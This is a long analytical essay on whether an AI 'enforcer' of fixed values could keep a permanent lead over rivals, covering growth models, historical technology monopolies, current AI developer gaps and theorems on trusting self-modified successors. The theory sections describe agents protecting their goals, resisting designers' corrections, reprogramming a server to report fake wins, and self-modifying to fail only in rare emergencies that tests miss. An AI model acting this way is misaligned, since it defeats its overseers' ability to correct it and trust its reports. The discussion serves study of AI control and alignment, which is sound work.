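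Rivals cannot overtake the enforcer by copying it, because at L = 1 there is nothing left to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds this into a model of two countries that might agree to pause AI development. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from copying. If the leader halts, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. Gan fitted the model to the 12-month figure, which comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the figure is an assumption and not a finding. The effect of hardware is more informative. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

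### Growth that feeds on itself

Copying narrows a lead, but feedback can widen it. After AGI, a country could spend its output on more AIs and robots, which would act as extra workers and produce still more output. Davidson argues that growth might then keep accelerating. In the simplest version of the argument, countries neither trade nor copy one another, and each economy follows the hyperbola Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t). Its growth rate, kY, is proportional to its output, so the larger economy always grows faster.

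Suppose an enforcer's economy is twice the size of its rivals' and each economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, starting at 5% a year for the enforcer and 2.5% for the rivals. The ratio of the enforcer's output to theirs rises from 2 to 3 after ten years, 5 after fifteen and 21 after nineteen. The formula gives the enforcer infinite output in year 20, so the model has to break down before then. In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill expects the same mechanism to make even a small lead decisive during an intelligence explosion, when AIs rapidly build better AIs.

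One of several objections Davidson considers is about trade. Countries that trade freely grow as a single economy, so a leader has to start with more than half of world output or the others can band together and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise its share above half, and notes that the US and its allies together already produce more than half. An enforcer that was only the largest of many powers would have the same problem, though it could forbid its rivals to band together, which the United States cannot do.

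No country is self-sufficient. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A leader with more than half of total output would still be on course to outgrow the rest, and it could reduce its losses by withdrawing from trade gradually.

Davidson finds the objection that other countries could copy the leader's technology fairly convincing. The developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on training techniques from American companies. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which included a graph of performance rising with computing time, was alone enough to make similar systems much easier to reproduce. Anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. Most of the world's factories and workers would also be outside the leading country, so its AI companies would earn the most by teaching foreigners to build the new machines. Davidson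 tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. This leaves aside whether other countries would use military force to keep the leader from outgrowing them.

An enforcer meets these conditions better than the United States does. It has no competing companies that might sell its secrets, and it may be able to make copying a crime everywhere. It is less clear how well it could keep secrets. A commenter on Forethought's essay argued that leaks would largely stop once AIs did the research, because no human would know anything worth leaking and no human spy could join a company staffed by AIs. Even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow the world unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. In *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, Whitfill doubts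 that self-improvement protects a lead at all. If OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7 and GPT-7 to train GPT-8, a fast follower could use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 without having paid for GPT-6 or GPT-7.

They differ on whether a follower can get hold of the leader's newest system. An enforcer doesn't need to sell access to its best AIs, but it may have to station many of them among the people they police. If rivals stole one complete copy, they would gain years of progress in a day, which a smooth copying rate like c cannot represent.

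*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) combines feedback and copying in one model. It treats AI developers as a network in which each has its own self-improvement loop and some pass improvements to others. In the model, closed laboratories with strong loops and little exchange diverge gradually, as small differences add up over successive cycles. An enforcer relying on feedback to widen its lead might therefore need many upgrades before the lead was safe.

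Feedback can also come from sources other than intelligence. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report on AGI and economic dominance, Sytsma (2026) simulated a leader and a follower under thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some, diffusion closed the gap, while in others even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. An intelligence explosion could cause this, but a leader could also pull away by learning from the wide use of its systems or by reinvesting its earnings in hardware. Reinvestment is the most attractive route for an enforcer because adding machines puts its values at less risk. Sytsma also found that a follower gains far more by intervening while the gap is small, so rivals have the most reason to resist an enforcer soon after it appears.

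### How far acceleration can go

In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord shows that growth faster than exponential need not reach infinity by a finite date. He proves that this can happen only if generation times, the time each AI takes to design and train the next, shrink towards zero quickly enough. If generation times cannot fall below some minimum, and each generation improves capability by a fixed percentage, growth eventually becomes exponential again, though much faster than before.

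Testing adds to the generation time. Suppose each round doubles capability. If rivals need three months for a round and the enforcer needs six because it checks its successors thoroughly, a tenfold lead lasts only about 20 months. The enforcer can keep its lead while testing this thoroughly only if its rivals cannot run the same self-improvement loop.

It is uncertain whether AI development has reached the accelerating stage. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, modelled the feedback loops behind AI progress. Each step in a loop has an elasticity, which measures how strongly it responds to an improvement in the step before, and whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. Their rough calculation in September 2026 suggested that the loops were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration,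 but seemed to be getting stronger.

### Near the physical limits

Any kind of growth stops when there is nothing left to improve. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which its publisher calls a rough research note, estimates how much further AI can improve. It measures progress in "effective compute", the amount of computation adjusted for how well the software uses it.

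- Better software could add about 12 orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, while the note projected 10²⁹ for training GPT-6. That leaves a factor of 100,000 to match the brain, and the note adds another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because the brain itself is far from optimal.
- Better chips could add about 6. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, known as Landauer's limit, and today's chips use a few million times more energy per operation than it seems to require. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might go further.
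- Making more chips could add about 5 with the solar energy available on Earth, and about 9 more with the whole output of the Sun.

Together these come to 23 orders of magnitude on Earth and 32 with all of the Sun's energy. Steady growth would cover 32 orders of magnitude in 106 years at one doubling a year, or in about 2,500 years at 3% a year. Unless something halts growth, an enforcer meant to last a million years would have to keep up with it for less than 0.3% of that time at either rate.

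As both sides approach the same ceiling, the lead in quality disappears. Suppose the enforcer is ten times as capable as its rivals, both start out doubling every year, and growth slows smoothly towards a ceiling 1,000 times the rivals' starting level. After five years the enforcer is still 7.9 times as capable, because both are far from the ceiling. The ratio falls to 1.8 after ten years and 1.03 after fifteen. The lead shrinks because the enforcer nears the ceiling first and has less left to discover, even if it makes no mistakes.

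Once technology reaches its limits, only resources matter. Davidson points out that a country producing 90% of world output thanks to better technology would then lose its advantage as others caught up. If it had already taken control of the solar system's resources, it would keep the advantage permanently. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so an enforcer that held the rest could run a billion times as much hardware as rivals confined to the planet. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take nearly everything in space or only about 60% of it.

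An enforcer with more resources than its rivals could also stop improving its AIs before they reached the ceiling. If capability is roughly hardware times quality, an enforcer with a permanent tenfold advantage in hardware could freeze its AIs at a tenth of the highest possible quality, and its rivals could at best match its capability.

All this assumes that everyone faces the same ceiling. Ord lists several that might come first, such as the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or a shortage of training data. He also thinks different intelligence explosions might stop at different levels. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an enforcer might choose a less effective type of AI because that type has more stable goals. Such an enforcer could plateau at a lower level than a rival with a different design. It would then fall behind permanently, even though it had improved as far as it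 could.

### Which pattern applies when

Ord sketches an intelligence explosion in four stages: exponential growth at human speed, acceleration as AIs take over the research, faster exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau. If this is right, an enforcer's prospects depend a good deal on when it takes power.

During the acceleration, a lead of a few months can turn into a very wide gap in capability, and an enforcer that guards its secrets has its best chance of widening its lead. A pause would also set it back the most during this period. In the exponential periods before and after, it must grow as fast as its rivals to keep its lead, and copying will shrink that lead wherever research is open or trade is free. On the plateau it no longer needs to improve, but it must already have claimed its resources.

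### When the ratio misleads

The ratio of the enforcer's capability to its rivals' capability is the wrong measure if rivals can destroy the enforcer without catching up with it. Suppose a weapon takes a fixed capability W to build and cannot be defended against. The enforcer's own capability is then irrelevant. If W is 100 times the rivals' present capability, and that capability doubles every year, they will have the weapon in 6.6 years. An enforcer that started ten times as capable as its rivals and also doubled every year would still be ten times as capable when they destroyed it. Vacuum decay, if anyone can trigger it, would be a weapon of this kind.

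More often, a stronger enforcer is harder to destroy. One way to write this is W = wEᵃ, where w is a constant and the exponent a describes how well defence keeps up with the enforcer's general capability. If a = 1, the enforcer's safety margin W/R depends only on the ratio L, and if a = 0, the threshold W is fixed. For values in between, the margin changes at the rate a·g_E − g_R, so it shrinks even when both sides grow equally fast and L stays constant. For example, if a = 0.5, the margin starts at 100 and both sides double yearly, the margin halves every two years and falls to 1 after about 13 years. To hold it steady, the enforcer would have to grow at twice its rivals' rate.

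Thresholds can also work in the enforcer's favour. Where defence is much easier than attack, rivals need more than parity to win. If they had to be ten times as capable as the enforcer to defeat it, and their capability doubled every year, an enforcer that stopped improving with a tenfold lead would survive for 6.6 years, compared with 3.3 years if parity were enough.

Whether a lead appears to shrink also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating system. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, and on that measure the same progress is exponential. Suppose an enforcer starts at 1,000 and its rivals at 100, and both grow at the same rate until they reach 100 billion and 10 billion. The enforcer's score is always 10 times its rivals'. On a scale of powers of ten, the scores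 go from 3 against 2 to 11 against 10, so the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.1 even though nothing has changed about who would win.

A leader's time to respond can also shrink while the ratio of its capability to a follower's holds steady. In Gan's model, both countries can agree to pause research while their stocks of chips keep growing. The gap in capability stays the same, but a follower that secretly broke the agreement could reach the leader's level in 12 months at the start of the pause and in only 5.7 months two years later. An enforcer that bans AI research but lets hardware accumulate would likewise have less and less time to discover a violation and respond to it.

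### Growth rates the enforcer can change

These models leave out values, so E is the same whether an enforcer has drifted from its values or stayed faithful to them. Sytsma's simulations also assume that AGI systems work reliably and stay under control. The most important omission is the enforcer's power over its rivals. The formulas treat g_R and c as given, but an enforcer could lower both by banning research and guarding its secrets.

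If such a ban cut the rivals' growth from 3% a year to 0.3%, a frozen enforcer's tenfold lead would last about 770 years instead of 78. For the lead to last a million years, the rivals' growth would have to average less than 0.00023% a year. An enforcer that freezes well short of the physical limits therefore needs a ban that stops research almost completely. A ban that only slows research may be enough for an enforcer that is still improving, or that needs a few more decades to reach those limits.

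## The record of real technological leads

No government has ever policed the whole world's research, so there is no direct historical evidence of how long an enforcer could keep its lead. But governments have often tried to keep a valuable or dangerous technology to themselves. In 1946 the United States proposed a world authority that would have policed atomic energy much as an enforcer would police its rivals. Its designers concluded that such an authority could not control a technology without also advancing it.

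### An authority that had to do research

In January 1946, the US government asked five consultants to study how the world might control atomic energy. One was Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the first atomic bombs. The group's study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

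The Acheson-Lilienthal Report records a unanimous decision to reject the obvious plan, in which countries promise not to build bombs and an international agency inspects their plants. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, and the work would be so dreary that capable people would avoid it. Much of the nuclear work was also nearly identical for peaceful and military purposes, so inspectors would often have to guess at a country's intentions.

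Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind the people they inspected. They could hardly search for a factory that used a principle they didn't know, and a country that discovered a new way to evade inspection would keep it secret. The consultants concluded that the agency had to be "at least as inventive and at least as well informed" as anyone trying to evade it.

They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium, run the dangerous plants itself and do its own research, including research on atomic explosives. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for example, were huge and used enormous amounts of power. They thought such plants would probably always be that large, but no law of nature required it, so the Authority had to be the first to know if someone found a more compact method.

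Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) called for the Authority to be "the world's leader in the field of atomic knowledge and development" and gave it the sole right to study atomic explosives. Baruch also wanted violators to face swift punishment that no great power could veto. The American ambassador Smith (1946) reported from Moscow that the Soviet Union proposed a simple ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of existing ones. The Soviet Union rejected Baruch's plan, and the Authority was never created.

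The consultants' argument applies to any enforcer whose rivals keep inventing things. They assumed rivals would, because they thought attempts to suppress curiosity always fail, and they wanted universities and companies to do as much safe research as possible. An enforcer that could halt research altogether would have less need to stay ahead of it.

The plan depended on uranium as well as knowledge. Bombs require uranium. If the Authority owned all of it, anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever they meant to do with the ore. The nearest equivalent for AI is probably advanced computer chips, which are harder to monopolize because they have many other uses, while uranium had few in 1946.

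An AI enforcer would also face a problem that the consultants' Authority would not. To know more about AI than its rivals, it would have to study systems more capable than itself, and the surest way to study them is to build them. Building one would create the kind of rival the enforcer was trying to prevent, even if it never let that system take over its role. The Authority could learn everything about bombs and still be an organization of people with the same purposes.

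### The American monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for just over four years, from its first test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Barnard and colleagues had predicted that the advantage would disappear, but few officials expected this to happen so soon. Dean Acheson's committee, which oversaw the work of Barnard's group, seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could build bombs within five years. In July 1949, a month before the Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

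Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Acheson's committee had similarly thought that the information the United States would need to disclose while negotiating its plan might shorten a five-year project by up to a year. If these estimates are right, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly to perhaps five or six years. In terms of the growth models, the rivals' own research mattered more than their copying.

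Controlling raw materials did not stop the Soviet Union either. The United States and Britain had been buying up high-grade uranium ore since 1944, but the Soviets found enough in the territory they controlled.

The Americans learned of the first Soviet atomic test only afterwards, when one of their aircraft collected radioactive dust over the Pacific. They had well over a hundred bombs by then and were still far ahead, but it was too late to prevent the Soviet Union from becoming a nuclear power. The United States then gained a new lead of three years by upgrading to the hydrogen bomb. It tested its first in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of comparable design in November 1955.

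Baruch had also pointed out a danger in sharing the technology under supervision. A country starting from nothing would need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized one of the Authority's plants might need only 12 months. An enforcer that stations its best AIs among the people they police takes a similar risk.

### Britain's export bans

In the eighteenth century, Britain tried to protect a commercial lead by law. A 1719 act made it a crime to recruit skilled workers for foreign employers, and workers who ignored an order to come home could lose their property and their rights as British subjects. From 1774 Parliament also banned the export of textile machinery, and it later extended the ban to machines for other industries.

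The bans did not stop the technology from spreading. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, emigrated in 1789 with the designs memorized, so customs officers could not find them. By the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island, about 20 years after Richard Arkwright opened the first such mill in England. The Boston merchant Francis Cabot Lowell toured British factories between 1810 and 1812, and by 1814 he and the mechanic Paul Moody had built a working power loom in Massachusetts.

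Parliament let skilled workers emigrate freely from 1824 and repealed the last bans on exporting machinery in 1843. By then British machine makers wanted foreign customers, and they argued that the bans only encouraged foreigners to build their own machines. The repeal has little bearing on an AI that enforces fixed values, because it would not give up a ban when manufacturers lobbied against it.

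Britain kept much of its lead in cotton after others copied its machines. It was still the world's largest exporter of cotton goods in the early twentieth century, partly because British firms kept improving their machines and had a large skilled workforce. A leader can stay ahead despite a good deal of copying if it keeps improving, but an enforcer worried that improving itself could change its values would like to avoid doing so.

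### Japan's guns

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths soon learned to make them, and by the end of the century Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. The warlord Toyotomi Hideyoshi confiscated weapons from the peasants in 1588. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, put the gunsmiths under official control and restricted what they could make, and production dwindled.

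Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made Japan famous as a society that abandoned an advanced weapon. Lords still kept guns in their armouries, and farmers used them to scare animals away from crops, but the guns hardly improved. In 1853 most Japanese guns were still matchlocks, which are set off by a burning cord. European armies had given up matchlocks around 1700.

The shoguns kept this up for about 250 years, far longer than the American monopoly or Britain's export bans lasted. They controlled almost everyone who could have built a better gun, and they restricted contact with foreigners. This ended in July 1853, when four American warships under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived near the capital with guns that fired explosive shells. The government could not resist them, so it signed a treaty with the United States the following year. The last shogun lost power in 1868.

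This is the best historical support for the idea that an enforcer can stop improving if everyone under its rule stops too. It is still weak evidence, because Japan was at peace for most of the period and few people had much reason to want better guns. A shogun facing determined rebels might have found the same controls much harder to maintain. The policy was eventually defeated by a foreign power that the shoguns could not police, and a world government would face no such power unless it encountered an alien civilization.

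### Gaps between AI developers

Leads among today's AI developers last for months. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI systems into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November 2026. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so five points equal about four months of progress.

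On 17 November, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2. Hong (2026) calls them the two models at the top of the index in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Nobody could copy a model like Fable 5.2 in eight days, so OpenAI must have been developing its own in parallel.

Small leads on the index may not mean much. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1, which scored 164. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Fable 5.1 a score of 166, a difference as large as that lead. The leader also depends on the task, since GPT-6 Astra was ahead in mathematics but Fable 5.1 was three points ahead in software engineering.

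Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, would be especially hard for an enforcer to police because nobody can recall a model once people have copies of it. The latest estimate of how far they trail closed models is from 3 December 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the score of the best open-weight model and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1, which had come out 93 days before the estimate. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights appeared on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model followed. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

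Other estimates range from three to seven months. Most come from *Open-weight models*, a page that collects Epoch AI's research, and one comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Date | Source | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
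| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Following furniture assembly from photos | 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General | 3 months |

The true gap could be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may be tuning their models to the public tests. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

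Converting between points and months is rough, too. Epoch AI estimated that the gap averaged four months, or eight points, from January to May 2026. But at 14 points a year, eight points would be about seven months. Even on the larger estimates, a leading developer that stopped improving would probably lose its lead over open-weight models within about a year. It might take somewhat longer if the followers depend on copying, as in Gan's model of a pause.

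A follower can be dangerous well before it catches up. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each, even though it was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. The hardware needed to match a powerful model also shrinks quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. An enforcer that looked for forbidden AI only in large data centres would therefore miss more of it each year.

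Developers have begun trying to keep rivals from using their models to catch up. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* describes safeguards that Anthropic built into its Fable model in June 2026 to stop outsiders from using it to develop frontier AI. Anthropic at first hid these safeguards to make them harder to get around, but disclosed them after an outcry. Such measures may slow copying, but they don't stop a rival from making the same discoveries itself.

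### Rivals out of reach

The American, British and Japanese governments all had rivals they could not control, and so do today's AI companies. The United States could not inspect Soviet laboratories, Britain could not close a mill in Rhode Island, and the shoguns had no power over the American navy. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden et al., Forethought) considers an institution with the resources to watch every rival as closely as it needs to. No historical leader has been in that position, so the failures of these leaders do not show that a worldwide enforcer would fail.

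These cases are much more relevant to the enforcer that MacAskill imagines upholding a constitution within a single country. It would have foreign rivals who could copy its technology and make their own discoveries. It would almost certainly have to keep improving to stay ahead of them, as would a worldwide enforcer until its control was complete.

Insiders would be a danger even to an enforcer that ruled the world. Klaus Fuchs spied for the Soviet Union while working at Los Alamos, and Samuel Slater learned his trade in an English mill before emigrating to the United States. An enforcer staffed by AIs would avoid this danger as long as those AIs stayed loyal. But each upgrade might weaken that loyalty, so an enforcer that improves to stay ahead of outsiders may become more vulnerable to its own AIs.

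## Theorems on whether an agent can trust its successor

An enforcer judges an upgrade by its current values, so it has a reason to refuse any upgrade that would change them. In a 2008 paper on the basic drives of AI systems, Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent AI would protect its goals in this way, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the AI still pursue it. Bostrom calls this "goal-content integrity" and thinks it is in a sense more fundamental than self-preservation. A program that can copy itself has no need to protect any particular machine, as long as something continues to pursue its goals.

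The argument applies only to final goals, and Bostrom describes situations in which an agent might deliberately change even those. It might do so because others care what its goals are, or to win the trust of partners who would rather deal with an agent that values keeping promises for its own sake. It might have the goal of becoming a different kind of agent, such as a more compassionate one. It might also discard part of its goals to save storage and computation, if that part is very unlikely to affect any decision. An enforcer has few equals to bargain with, so it should rarely need to win their trust. Discarding rarely used goals is more worrying, because a constitution may contain rules for emergencies that almost never happen.

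Even an enforcer that is designed to keep its values has to work out which upgrades would preserve them. The theorems are mostly about how hard that is.

### Agents that foresee their own changes

Everitt and colleagues turned Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. In each round, the agent acts and chooses either the policy (its rule for picking actions) or the utility function (its measure of how good an outcome is) that it will use in the next round. It can make any change to itself at any time. The agent multiplies utility by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, for each round of delay, so later utility counts for less.

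They compared three kinds of agent, which differ in how they value a plan.

| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its future actions to follow | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Either its present or its future policy | Gives itself goals that are trivially easy to satisfy |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present policy | Indifferent, so it may damage itself by accident |
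| Realistic | Its present goals | The policy it will have then | Makes only harmless changes |

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. The hedonistic agent makes the replacement because every board position will then get the highest score. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing as before whatever it does to itself, so it has no reason to make or avoid the change. The realistic agent predicts that its altered self would stop trying to win, so it leaves its utility function alone because its present goal is to win.

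For the realistic agent, the value of an action is

Q = E[u + γV′],

where u is the utility it gets at once, V′ is the value of everything its next policy will go on to do, and E is the average over what it might observe. It measures both u and V′ by its present goals. Suppose it considers adopting a policy that would act worse than its present one after some possible observation. V′ is then lower for that observation and no higher for any other, so Q is lower, and an agent that always picks the highest Q will not adopt the policy. Whatever policy it does adopt is therefore as good as the present one, and the same reasoning applies in every later round.

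Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent will not change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues removed that condition by showing that their realistic agent will make only harmless changes even if it chooses freely between equally good options.

This result is what an enforcer would need, but it depends on very strong assumptions. The agent must know what every change to itself will do, and no one knows this about retraining a large neural network. It must also always find the best action. Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, since they define good performance by the same utility function that the agent maximizes.

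The theorem also permits some bad behaviour. The chess agent will not change its goal, but it might reprogram the chess server to report wins that never happened. A realistic agent will also resist if its designers gave it the wrong goals and try to correct the mistake. If the designers meant the agent to keep learning what its goals should be, it has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. An enforcer built to refine its understanding of a constitution might therefore make its first, crude interpretation permanent.

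### Agents that make small mistakes

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak) keeps the same model but drops the assumption that the agent always finds the best action. The agent's initial plan has a discounted utility at most a small amount ε below that of the best available plan.

The possible loss grows because of discounting. A loss of δ from round t onwards counts as only γ^(t−1)·δ at the start. The agent may accept any plan whose loss counts as less than ε at the start, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1). This limit grows exponentially with t until it reaches 1/(1−γ), the most utility the agent can lose.

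For example, let each round be a year and let γ be 0.99. The agent can then lose at most 100. If ε is 0.1, a thousandth of that, the possible loss doubles every 69 years and reaches 100 after about 690 years. By then the agent may be doing nothing that its original goals favour. Making the agent a thousand times more accurate would only delay this by another 690 years. Making it more patient delays this longer. With γ at 0.999 and ε still a thousandth of the maximum loss, the possible loss takes about 6,900 years to reach that maximum.

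An enforcer meant to last for millions of years should therefore discount the future as little as possible. But designers may have introduced discounting because planning over very long periods takes too much computation. They might have to choose between an enforcer that plans well and one that gives enough weight to the distant future to protect its values.

The agent can also modify itself to behave terribly only after some very rare event and still keep its expected loss below ε. An enforcer modified this way would uphold its constitution in ordinary times but abandon it in a particular kind of emergency, and few tests would reveal this.

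These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not argue that every imperfect agent would deteriorate like this. Their model also leaves out any way for people to correct the agent. The result still matters for an enforcer, because its values could deteriorate later even if its decisions today are guaranteed to be nearly perfect.

Other imperfections do not get worse with time. An agent that always finds the best action according to its goals and beliefs will not deliberately make them worse, even if they are slightly wrong. The damage can still be large. With γ at 0.99, the loss is at most 0.2 out of 100 for an error of one part in a thousand in the utility function, and at most 18 for an error of the same size in the agent's predictions.

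### Why an agent cannot vouch for its own reasoning

A realistic agent in these models can work out what its future self will do. An enforcer could not do that for a successor much more intelligent than itself, because it would have to be as capable as the successor to predict its every move. It has to reason about the successor in more general terms, which Fallenstein and Soares call "Vingean reflection", after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The LessWrong reference page *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did not know which moves it would play, but they understood how it searched, so they had good reason to believe that it would try to win.

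An enforcer might want more certainty than that and approve a successor only if it can prove that the successor will act acceptably. It cannot examine every future action in advance, but it could argue that the successor takes only actions it has proved acceptable, and that whatever the successor proves is true. The second claim is difficult to show.

Let T be the fixed set of axioms and rules from which the enforcer reasons. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that if T is consistent and strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, T cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, published by Martin Löb in 1955, extends this result by showing that T proves "if T proves A, then A is true" only for statements A that T already proves, and for those the guarantee is unnecessary.

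Suppose that, for some statement A, T proves "if A is provable, then A is true". Gödel's methods let us write a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then A is true".

1. Suppose L is provable. Then there is a proof in T that if L is provable, A is true. Anyone working in T can also check the proof of L and so confirm that L is provable. Together these give a proof of A.
2. Step 1 is itself simple enough to carry out inside T. So T proves "if L is provable, then A is provable".
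3. By assumption, T also proves "if A is provable, then A is true". Combining this with step 2 gives "if L is provable, then A is true".
4. But that sentence is L, so L is now proved.
5. By step 1, T therefore proves A.

The argument never uses the content of A, so if T had a general guarantee of its own correctness, the same steps would prove that 0 = 1.

Suppose that the enforcer and its successor both act only on proofs in T. The enforcer can prove that if the successor takes an action, T proves that action acceptable. To approve the successor, the enforcer must also show that the action really is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for actions that it can prove acceptable itself. A successor with more axioms is no easier to trust, because it can prove everything T proves and more. The enforcer can trust a successor with sufficiently weak axioms, but then each generation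 reasons from weaker axioms than the one before.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the "Löbian obstacle". They were studying "tiling agents", which build successors that share their essential properties, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Even if both systems reason flawlessly, the older one cannot prove it, so the obstacle does not imply that the successor is dangerous. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) shows how odd this is with a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems. The machine knows that the assistant reasons exactly as the machine does. Yet when the assistant reports that it has proved a statement, the machine cannot rely on the statement until it has checked the whole proof line by line. The machine would have the same problem with its own work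 if it had a short argument that a proof existed but the proof itself was astronomically long.

The problem extends beyond machines that demand proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, used in game theory, computer science and philosophy, become inconsistent once agents can form self-referring sentences about their own beliefs. It proposes two alternatives that avoid this.

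### Partial solutions and their costs

The most direct solution is to start with strong axioms and weaken them with each successor. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, and so on. An enforcer that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₉₈. After 100 upgrades, the current successor reasons in T₀ and cannot approve another.

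This may be less of a problem for an enforcer than for an agent that hopes to improve forever. If each upgrade doubled its capability, an enforcer would reach the estimated physical limits after about 106 upgrades. It could start at T₁₀₀₀ and have levels to spare, though its designers would have to accept all of that theory's axioms at the outset. It would use up levels faster if it also had to justify trusting its own future self between upgrades.

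Weaver explains that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and no agent's deductive strength falls below a chosen level. Both constructions depend on unusual logical devices. One uses a number with no definite value that decreases by one at each generation but never reaches zero.

Unlimited trust in successors can also lead to what Yudkowsky called the "procrastination paradox". Suppose an agent must press a button at some time, but it doesn't matter when. The agent proves that its successor will make sure somebody presses the button, so it leaves the job undone. The successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

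Weaver's own approach replaces "provable" with "assertible", meaning that a perfect rational justification exists. An agent that has established that A is assertible may then do anything that A itself would permit. Weaver shows how to build a formal system that proves all of its own theorems assertible without contradiction, so the machine can rely on its assistant's reports.

This approach requires a more restrictive logic. The agent cannot assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false, and it cannot generally infer A from "A is assertible". Its axioms must also be true, not just consistent. Weaver gives an example of consistent but false axioms from which "0 = 1" becomes assertible. Since everything follows from 0 = 1, an agent that used those axioms would have permission to do anything.

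Letting a successor act for itself is much harder to justify than relying on its theorems. Weaver suggests avoiding the problem by using the successor only as an adviser, while the old enforcer keeps control of the police robots. The old enforcer would benefit from the adviser's discoveries, but it would still make every decision, and because it is slower and less capable, it might act too late against a fast rival. For a successor that does act, Weaver offers another endless countdown, this time in degrees of assertibility, and doubts that the problem as posed has any ordinary solution.

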